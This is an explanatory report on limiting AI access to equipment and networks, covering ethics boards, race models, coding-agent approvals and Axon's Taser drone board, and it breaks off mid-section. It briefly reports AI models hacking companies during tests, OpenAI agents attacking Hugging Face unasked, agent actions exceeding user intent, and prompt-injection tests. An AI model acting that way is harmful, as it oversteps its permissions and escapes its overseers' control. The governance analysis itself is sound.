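# How companies and governments limit AI access to machines and networks, and what the limits cost

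## What access to machines and networks means, and who can limit it

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, an access restriction is a limit on what an AI system can reach or operate. Physical access is the ability to move or operate equipment, such as a drone, a robot, a vehicle, a weapon or an industrial plant. Network access is the ability to reach and act on computers outside the one the system runs on, including computers on the open internet. Developers grant both because customers want AI systems to do a job, not only describe it. Many of the resulting products are agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

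A company that restricts a system pays for the engineering, may lose speed or performance, and may lose sales to less restricted rivals. One response is to let people who are not responsible for sales decide on restrictions, or at least have a say in them. These people may sit on an ethics board, a standing group that a company sets up to judge whether its AI products or uses are acceptable. How much a board can achieve depends partly on the kind of access at stake and partly on how much power the company has actually given it.

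### Four degrees of access

At the lowest degree, a system only advises. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review. The physician can catch a wrong suggestion before it hurts anyone.

A system at the second degree acts on networks without a person in between. A financial program that once recommended trades now places them. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google reported in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

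The third degree is operating equipment. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, and medical systems that administer treatment themselves through connected devices. Mistakes here can harm a patient permanently, whereas an administrator can often restore a corrupted database from a backup.

At the fourth degree, a system can apply force to people. One example is the Taser-firing drone that the police supplier Axon proposed in 2022. A delivery robot injures people only when something goes wrong, so proof that it works as designed is good evidence that it is safe. The same proof is much weaker evidence for an armed drone, because it is designed to hurt or disable people.

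Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn part of this into a score from 0 to 5, which combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. An agent scores 3 if it has tightly constrained powers in a physical setting, or intermediate powers that can affect the world only through human intermediaries. An agent with comprehensive control over a physical setting scores 5. They offer the numbers as rough heuristics. Their three settings (simulated, human-mediated and physical) don't clearly cover an agent that logs into a stranger's server, because it needs no human intermediary but touches no tangible object. The Gemini break-ins are hard to classify for the same reason.

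The same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and environment. A company can therefore lower the risk by removing a connection, without retraining the model, though a customer who adds a connection can raise the risk again.

### How network access becomes physical access

Operational technology is the engineering term for programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which divides sites that use it into levels. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom. Above them are local controllers, small computers that each regulate one process, and then the supervisory systems that staff use to watch and direct a process or a whole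 site. The ordinary business network is at the top.

If the links between levels carry data upward only, an intruder on the business network can read data about the plant but cannot control it. When a link also carries commands or log-ins downward, a program with an employee's credentials can operate equipment without having a robotic body. For example, it can open a supervisory screen and enter an instruction, which the supervisory system relays to a controller that closes a valve.

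In Poland, for example, an attack on the control systems of a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The operators reacted quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Such attacks do not require AI, and they remain rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count by Waterfall Security Solutions of 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. As a security vendor, Waterfall has little commercial reason to undercount.

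According to CISA, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly work at the business levels, sometimes on data that the plant has exported. That leaves several layers between the model and equipment such as valves. But equipment vendors have begun to build AI into their devices, some of which may need an internet connection to function.

### Five kinds of limit

The firmest limit is to leave the capability out. A robot without a gripper cannot pick anything up, whatever instructions it receives. For software, CISA similarly advises plant operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before adopting AI, and to agree with vendors on when the operator can switch AI features off. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

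Isolation cuts an AI system's connection to machines or networks without reducing its capabilities. CISA recommends that plants send data to an AI system through one-way transfers, so that the system can analyse a turbine without any path back to it. Isolation depends on correct configuration. In August 2026, according to KTVU, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test run by the startup Irregular.

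Human approval means that a person must authorise an action before the system takes it, so its strength depends on that person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels and places the user as approver at the fourth, just below the level at which the user only watches and has an emergency off switch. It identifies a problem at the approver's level, which is how to keep users from disengaging and granting meaningless approvals. CISA warns that where AI directly influences the controls, trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Approval therefore suits actions that can wait, such as restarting a pump, much better than urgent ones, such as braking a car.

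A use restriction forbids the customer, by contract or policy, to do something the system can still do. For example, a robot maker might sell a machine on condition that the buyer never mounts a weapon on it. How well a company can enforce a restriction depends heavily on how it delivers the product. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe "structured access", in which customers use a model through an online interface without receiving a copy. The company can then check who its customers are and cut off their access. If a buyer runs the software on its own machines, the company may be able to do little except sue.

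Delaying release mainly allows time to put the other limits in place. One form of delay is staged release, in which the developer publishes a smaller model first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse is found. OpenAI championed this approach with its early language model GPT-2. A newer example came on 30 November 2026 from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for a new system by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

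### The bodies that can impose a limit

Management can order any of these limits on an ordinary working day. Other bodies matter when management would rather not.

An advisory board is an ethics board whose recommendations the company may reject. Its members often come from outside the company, as on the council that Google announced in 2019 and closed a week later. Such a board can influence the company mainly through its arguments and its members' reputations.

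An internal review committee consists of a company's employees. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, for example, advises the company's leadership on AI. Schuett and colleagues note that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures. Employees have the advantage of hearing about products early, but their managers can overrule or dissolve the committee.

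A safety committee is a group of a company's directors with formal authority over safety decisions, such as delaying a release. Directors outrank management, so the committee can give managers orders. OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Finally, a separate legal entity may have control rights over the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) lays out the original terms, under which the trust chose one of five directors at first and would later choose three. Stokel-Walker reports that by the time Anthropic listed its shares in November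 2026, the trust could appoint four of seven. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

The trustees can influence products only indirectly, through their power over who serves as a director. If they objected to a release, they would have to replace directors, or threaten to, and the directors would then have to overrule management. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic to refer such decisions to its directors. He called the selection of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

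### Five design questions

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five questions: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. Nobody has measured which designs reduce harm, so their answers are reasoned expectations based on a handful of real boards. They ask how a board could reduce risk in general, but whether it can stop a product depends on the same design choices.

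A board's responsibilities determine whether it takes part in a decision. It might advise the directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, review risk management, interpret the company's ethical principles or receive whistleblowers. Only overseeing releases gives the board a direct part in deciding whether a product ships. A board that interprets principles can influence that decision by ruling that a product violates one. A board that advises on strategy can argue against a military partnership before any product exists, though it usually cannot make the directors follow its advice. The charter also has to require the company to consult the board. Axon, for example, announced its Taser drone without consulting its board first. Other teams may check a product less thoroughly if they count on the board to do it, which is dangerous when the board has time only for a quick look.

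The main choice of legal structure is between a board inside the company and a separate organisation under contract to it. The contract can bind the company to the board's decisions, which is very difficult to arrange for an internal group. Outsiders are also freer to say no, since a manager cannot punish them with a bad posting, but they are slower to learn how the company works. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it takes power away from them.

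A company that appoints every board member can weaken the board's veto by gradually filling the board with people who approve things. Schuett and colleagues would let the board choose its own later members, and would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never because of a member's decision on substance. None of the external boards they examined seemed to require full-time work, and a member who attends a few meetings a year will struggle to contradict engineers who have spent two years on a product. Expertise and seniority also help, especially on a board that can only persuade.

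A board's voting rules can decide the outcome of a close vote. If seven members of a ten-member board are present, a motion needs four votes when the rules require a majority of those present, and six when they require a majority of all members. A high threshold makes a board less likely to act, and the effect of inaction depends on the default. A deadlock stops a product that needs the board's consent, but lets it through if it goes ahead unless the board objects. A board that cannot call its own emergency meetings may not meet before the decision is made.

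Even a good contract gives an ethics board limited power over a company. The board cannot physically make the company comply, and the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board's decisions. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content. Other boards can publish their objections or resign, and may hope that employees or shareholders will support them.

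A board needs money and information to be able to object. Meta's Oversight Board has a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta pays into a trust several years in advance so that it cannot easily use the money as leverage. Access to information is harder to protect, because a company can withhold a test result, delay it or bury it in a long document, and an external board may never find out. Schuett and colleagues suggest that boards check what management tells them against what they hear from internal auditors, trusted employees and outside experts. For a robot, a board could pay an independent laboratory to repeat the collision tests.

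### A warehouse robot before two boards

Suppose a company sells warehouse robots that wait for a worker's approval before entering an aisle with people in it. Its engineers propose a version that lets an AI agent, connected to the warehouse's order system, decide when to enter. The new robot moves a fifth more boxes per shift, and a competitor already sells a similar one. The company takes the proposal to a nine-member ethics board. Six members vote to keep human approval until the company has run a three-month trial, and three vote to ship.

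If the board is advisory, its vote only results in a letter to the chief executive, who may follow it or ship the robots within days anyway. Members can then resign or publish their reasons, and the company might lose some customers over the bad press, but the robots will already be deployed.

Suppose the board now has a veto, through a contract that requires a majority of its members to approve any new robot that moves among people before it ships. The same six votes would block the product. The company could run the trial and accept three months of lost sales. If it had negotiated an override clause, it could use that instead. Schuett and colleagues mention one that lets directors overrule the board with the same majority that the board achieved. If that means the same share of votes, the threshold is two thirds, so five of seven directors would have to agree, compared with four for an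 ordinary motion. The company could also ship anyway and pay for the breach. If the penalty is $2 million and the head start is worth $10 million, it would gain $8 million by ignoring the veto.

The engineers might also install the agent as a software update on robots already in the warehouses. The contract covers only new robots, so the company would not have to ask the board.

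## How a restriction can cost a company its advantage

If the warehouse-robot company keeps human approval, it pays directly for the trial and for the workers who approve each entry. It also loses performance and time, and some customers go to the competitor.

The company would have to pay the direct expense and put up with slower robots even if it had no competitors. How many sales it loses depends on what its rivals do, and it would avoid most of those losses if every seller had to accept the same limit. A company can therefore refuse to restrict its own product while sincerely supporting a rule that restricts everyone's.

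### An invented example with two firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms sell similar AI-controlled machines, and restricting the machines costs a firm $20 million. If only one firm restricts its machines, it loses $40 million in sales (assumed to be all profit) to the other. A firm that does not restrict its machines has a 5% chance of an accident that costs $2 billion, so the expected cost is $100 million. The firm bears 40% of that, or $40 million, and outsiders such as injured people and taxpayers bear the rest.

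The table gives each firm's expected result in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B restricts | Firm B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restricts** | A: −20, B: −20 | A: −60, B: 0 |
| **Firm A does not restrict** | A: 0, B: −60 | A: −40, B: −40 |

If A expects B to restrict, A loses $20 million by restricting too and breaks even by not restricting, because the extra sales cover its share of the expected accident cost. If A expects B not to restrict, A loses $60 million by restricting and $40 million by not restricting. A is $20 million better off without the restriction in both cases, and the same is true for B. So neither firm restricts and each loses $40 million, although each would lose only $20 million if both restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

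A joint promise to restrict AI access does not solve the problem, because each firm still gains $20 million by breaking it. A penalty above $20 million would solve it if every violation were detected. If only half were detected, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

Greater liability would also lead firms to restrict. Restricting costs a firm $60 million in direct expense and sales at stake, but the firm avoids its share of a $100 million expected accident cost. If each firm bore more than 60% of accident costs, it would do better to restrict whatever the other did. If the firms bore less than 20%, they would not want even a joint rule, because the restriction would cost them more than their share of the accidents. Outsiders would then have more reason to want a rule, because they would bear more of the accident costs.

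The threshold depends heavily on how many customers switch. If only $10 million in sales moved, the threshold would fall to 30%, and both firms would restrict AI access even without a rule requiring it.

### A race with one winner

The firms in the example share a market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher situation, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner's project matters. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

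A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a less skilled team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winning team's project then has an 80% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

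Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its project is now riskier by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value is 1 or more, the teams choose total safety.

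With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and therefore a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose total safety.

The result changes, surprisingly, if every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leading team is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. So it lets the leader win when the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

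For two teams at maximum enmity with µ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities, about 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when all capabilities are public. When enmity and µ are low, the risk can be higher with private information than with public information. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower the risk when information is private and µ is high. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

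Liability helps much less here than in the two-firm example, because the winning team already bears the full harm of a disaster and still cuts safety, since it also dreads losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, common aims and joint projects, and merging teams where possible. The number of teams may be hard to control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

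The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, precautions always slow it down, and second place has no commercial value.

### Later models and an experiment

*To regulate or not* (2019) later relaxed some of these assumptions. In its model, teams choose in every round whether to follow safety precautions. Following them has a direct cost and slows development, while skipping them creates a risk of disaster that grows as a team skips more of them.

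*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public finds out a team is careless, in which case its products earn nothing. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If carelessness makes a team twice as fast as its careful rival, the team gets two thirds of the market instead of the half it would get by being careful too. Leaving aside the direct cost of safety and the risk of disaster, carelessness therefore raises its expected earnings only if the chance of exposure is below one in four.

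*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, also from 2026, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can race endlessly when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This is a sharper disagreement with the 2013 model, in which ignorance makes everyone safer. The likely explanation is that firms that meet repeatedly can cooperate, but a firm is reluctant to hold back if its rival might be racing in secret. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could hinder agreements.

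*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also splits the incentive to race into discounting of the future, harm to others, and the contest for the prize. Liability addresses the harm to others, but the contest would remain even if firms paid for every accident. Reducing it takes coordination or a smaller prize. One way to shrink the prize is a windfall clause, in which firms promise, before anyone has won, to share any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a clause to the race model. Sharing makes losing less painful, so the clause should work much like lower enmity between firms.

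In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Appetite for risk alone did not explain their decisions. The participants had no directors, customers or regulators to answer to, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to choose unsafe development than of what a company would do.

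### What limits on coding agents cost

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, originally asked for human approval before most actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. In the newer auto mode, an automated check replaces human approval and blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that users at businesses that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

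That 25% is a rough measure of the performance lost by requiring human approval. It could easily be too high, because customers chose whether to adopt auto mode, and the keenest users may already have been more productive. More changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

The approvals added little safety. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own work was at risk. But real users also seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions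 to make. They reject 39% of plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions.

Many users turn off permission requests to avoid having to answer them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether. A company that relies on human approval to prevent accidents therefore has to consider how many customers will still have the requests turned on after a month of answering them.

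Isolating an agent can interrupt its work less than making it ask permission for each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. Claude can act without asking inside those limits, and the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with free network access could send out secret files, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox.

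According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Isolation is therefore a small disadvantage when a job fits inside the sandbox, such as correcting a program already on the machine, but a much larger one when the customer wants the agent to book a delivery or restart a server.

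The automated check also makes mistakes. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, after which the agent usually had to make one more attempt. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The company has a commercial interest in these results, since customers get more out of an agent that works for hours without interruption.

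Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial". He explained that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### When a restriction pays for itself

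A restriction can also attract customers. In the two-firm example, if a firm that restricts alone gained $10 million in sales instead of losing $40 million, the liability threshold would drop from 60% to 10%. Each firm bears 40% of accident costs, so both would then restrict out of self-interest.

Anthropic evidently expects some customers to care about safety, because it used a safety comparison in its announcement promoting auto mode. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version that could change the result.

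Restrictions may also help with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the company sometimes accepts near-term losses, but not always. He also points out that a company racing to lead on safety encourages others to race on capabilities too.

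Investors did not seem to mind the November delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and the same announcement included a proposed law that would also slow competitors.

Fortune (2026) argues more broadly that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is good evidence that restrictions need not ruin an industry. It is much weaker evidence that a company can thrive while restricting access alone, since regulation also applies to its competitors. The benefit of lower liability is also limited, because a careful firm saves only what it would otherwise have paid for an accident.

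### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In 2026, Anthropic gave competition as a reason for weakening one of its commitments. The company had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

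Version 3.0 dropped this pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and its appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

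Mentat's anonymous article *The pause Anthropic deleted* objects that the old promise was the only unconditional one in the policy, and that a pause now depends on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders. These leaders also have to answer for the revenue a pause would cost. But the promise was never fully binding, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

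Anthropic's main argument, as Mentat quotes it from the policy, is that one developer pausing while others press on "could result in a world that is less safe". Whether that is true depends on the kind of competition. In the two-firm example, a firm that restricts alone harms itself but makes the world safer, because it halves the total expected accident cost from $200 million to $100 million. In the race model, only the winner's precautions count, so a careful team that falls behind may let a reckless one win. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if the leading developer gains a decisive advantage, or at least a strong influence over how others behave. It is much less convincing for an ordinary product such as a coding agent, where several companies can sell to the same market for years.

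A company that pauses only when it can keep its lead will be least willing to pause when rivals are close behind. In the race model, that is also when the danger is greatest if capabilities are public. Still, Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model shows that it can hold back without the old pledge.

### Amodei's call to slow down together

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

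Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He argued that coordinating the pace of progress would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

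This is the joint rule from the two-firm example, and the evaluators are meant to expose cheating. They would check a company's practices from the inside, so they would not have to tell its rivals how capable its models are. That could avoid some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues associate with public information, though a company would probably learn something about its competitors from any negotiation over pace.

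According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the chief executives of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. An agreement that holds everyone to the same pace tends to preserve the leader's position, so the terms could be unfair even if Amodei is sincere.

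Anthropic took the step it could take alone. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access since mid-October. In November the company also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

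## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon Enterprise, the American company that makes the Taser, had an outside ethics board from 2018 to 2022. In its last year, the board examined a plan to put Tasers on drones and robots, and voted against it. This is the best documented case of an ethics board judging a physical AI product, because nine former members published their reasons. They wrote *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) with the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law that had staffed the board. The paper covers the plan, the safeguards the board wanted, the vote and the break with the company. The former members were one side in the dispute, so their version of its final days is worth comparing with what Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said at the time.

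A Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric shock, which makes a person's muscles contract involuntarily. Most people who are shocked have minor injuries or none, but some suffer head injuries or broken bones, and a few die. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers. Axon, which makes the Taser, is also the country's largest producer of body cameras, so its decisions about new products can affect nearly every police force.

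### What the board could do

Axon set up the board to advise it on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board had eleven members in 2019 and twelve in 2022, with backgrounds in fields such as AI, law, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon chose the first members. Existing members suggested later ones, and the board ratified them. A member could earn $15,000 a year, made up of a $5,000 annual payment and $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

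The board had no veto, but it had good access to information. Axon committed to six operating principles. The first was to give the board an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons whenever Axon was considering a technology with substantial ethical risks. Other principles required Axon to explain its algorithms, their training data and the ways customers might misuse them. Members signed non-disclosure agreements that covered products in development but left them free to discuss anything Axon had made public. Employees could take ethical concerns to one member, who served as an ombudsperson.

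As of 2019, Axon had never refused the board information, but the timing caused problems. Axon's presentations took up much of the first meetings, and members learned about one product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance.

Many civil rights groups distrusted the board from the start. In April 2018, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP wrote to it that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also signed the letter, although one of its lawyers later sat on the board. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements.

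Board members assessed each possible use of a product in four steps. They described the use without settling the design details, considered its benefits, considered its costs, and then looked for design changes that would improve the balance. A proposal could fail at the second step if they found no meaningful benefit. When considering costs, they looked at misuse, privacy, racial bias, the danger that police would gradually extend a product to new purposes, and how the rest of the industry would respond to Axon's precedent. They did not expect the framework to produce answers mechanically, and they often could not put numbers on costs and benefits.

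### The advice against face recognition

The board took its first public position on face recognition. Members considered three uses on body cameras that they expected to be less controversial than most: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose relatives had registered them, and spotting people on a short most-wanted list. All three turned out to be more complicated than they seemed. Identifying a driver on the spot might spare her a trip to the police station, but nobody on the board knew how often drivers had to make that trip. Requiring her consent would do little to protect her if she felt unable to refuse a police officer.

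In June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made far more errors on footage from moving cameras in poor light than in tests under ideal conditions, and it worked less well on women, young people and people of colour. The board wanted much greater accuracy and equal performance across groups before it would reconsider. It also wanted each community to decide through an open democratic process whether its police should have the technology.

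Axon agreed to keep face recognition off its body cameras. Smith (2025) recalls in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that police agencies wanted the feature at the time, so Axon probably gave up some sales. But Axon had told its ethics board that none of its staff was working on a face-matching product, so it had no project to write off. The board stressed the value of getting advice early, before design changes become too expensive.

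The following year, Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, its first product with automatic licence-plate recognition. It also dropped a feature that would have let the public send social media posts and web pages to the police as evidence, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*. So the board influenced Axon's products for a time, although Axon rejected some of its advice.

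### A pilot for Project ION

In 2021, Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. A handheld Taser's probes reach 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to stand closer to hit anyone reliably. An officer facing an armed person may not want to get that close and may use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser within range while the officer stayed back.

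Several members thought some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests or patrolling the border, deserved no further consideration. The board examined only the use it found most persuasive, which was replacing a gun with the drone when it would be dangerous for an officer to go near someone. It designed the best pilot it could and then asked whether even that pilot should go ahead, a process that took more than a year. One advantage of this method was that Axon could not answer a refusal by offering better safeguards, because the vote already assumed it would adopt them all.

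Axon had proposed some protections itself, including a log of all activity and a check of each user's identity. The board added many more. This table lists the main ones and who would have had to make them work.

| Safeguard | Who would have to make it work |
|---|---|
| No firearms and no autonomous use of the weapon | Axon |
| A lock on the trigger until a supervisor confirms that firing is lawful and within policy | Axon and police supervisors |
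| An independent audit of any AI that helps to aim | Axon and outside auditors |
| A public record of each use, with video | Axon and the police agency |
| Approval by legislators before an agency uses the drone | Elected lawmakers |
| An attempt to calm the situation first, unless the threat is imminent | Police officers |
| An officer on the scene, normally with a view of the drone and the suspect | Police officers |
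| Vetting of customers, and a way to disable the drone if they misuse it | Axon |

The ban on autonomous use required a human to decide on each shot, so an operator could not, for example, instruct the drone in advance to fire at every suspect holding a gun. AI could still help with aiming if it passed the audit. To enforce its rules on customers, the board discussed having Axon sell ION as a service, which would let the company block an irresponsible agency from operating the drone.

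The trigger lock added a second human approval, which would have suited a long stand-off. In a confrontation lasting a few seconds, waiting for that approval could have led the officer to use the gun that the drone was meant to replace.

### The vote

In May 2022, the board voted eight to four against the pilot. All twelve members agreed that police shootings were an urgent problem. Police in the United States had shot and killed more than 1,000 people over the past year, while the most recent annual figures for police killings were eleven in Germany and three in England and Wales. The four who voted for the pilot thought the drone could save many lives and that the safeguards reduced the risks enough for a trial in a few cities. Approval by elected lawmakers was particularly important to some of them.

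The majority doubted that the safeguards would work in American policing as it is. A use-of-force policy protects people only if someone enforces it, and officers already misuse ordinary Tasers despite such policies. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and officers who lose almost never pay the damages themselves. Axon could vet an agency but not everyone the agency might hire. Friedman and colleagues cite a study that found Florida's police agencies employed just under 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year.

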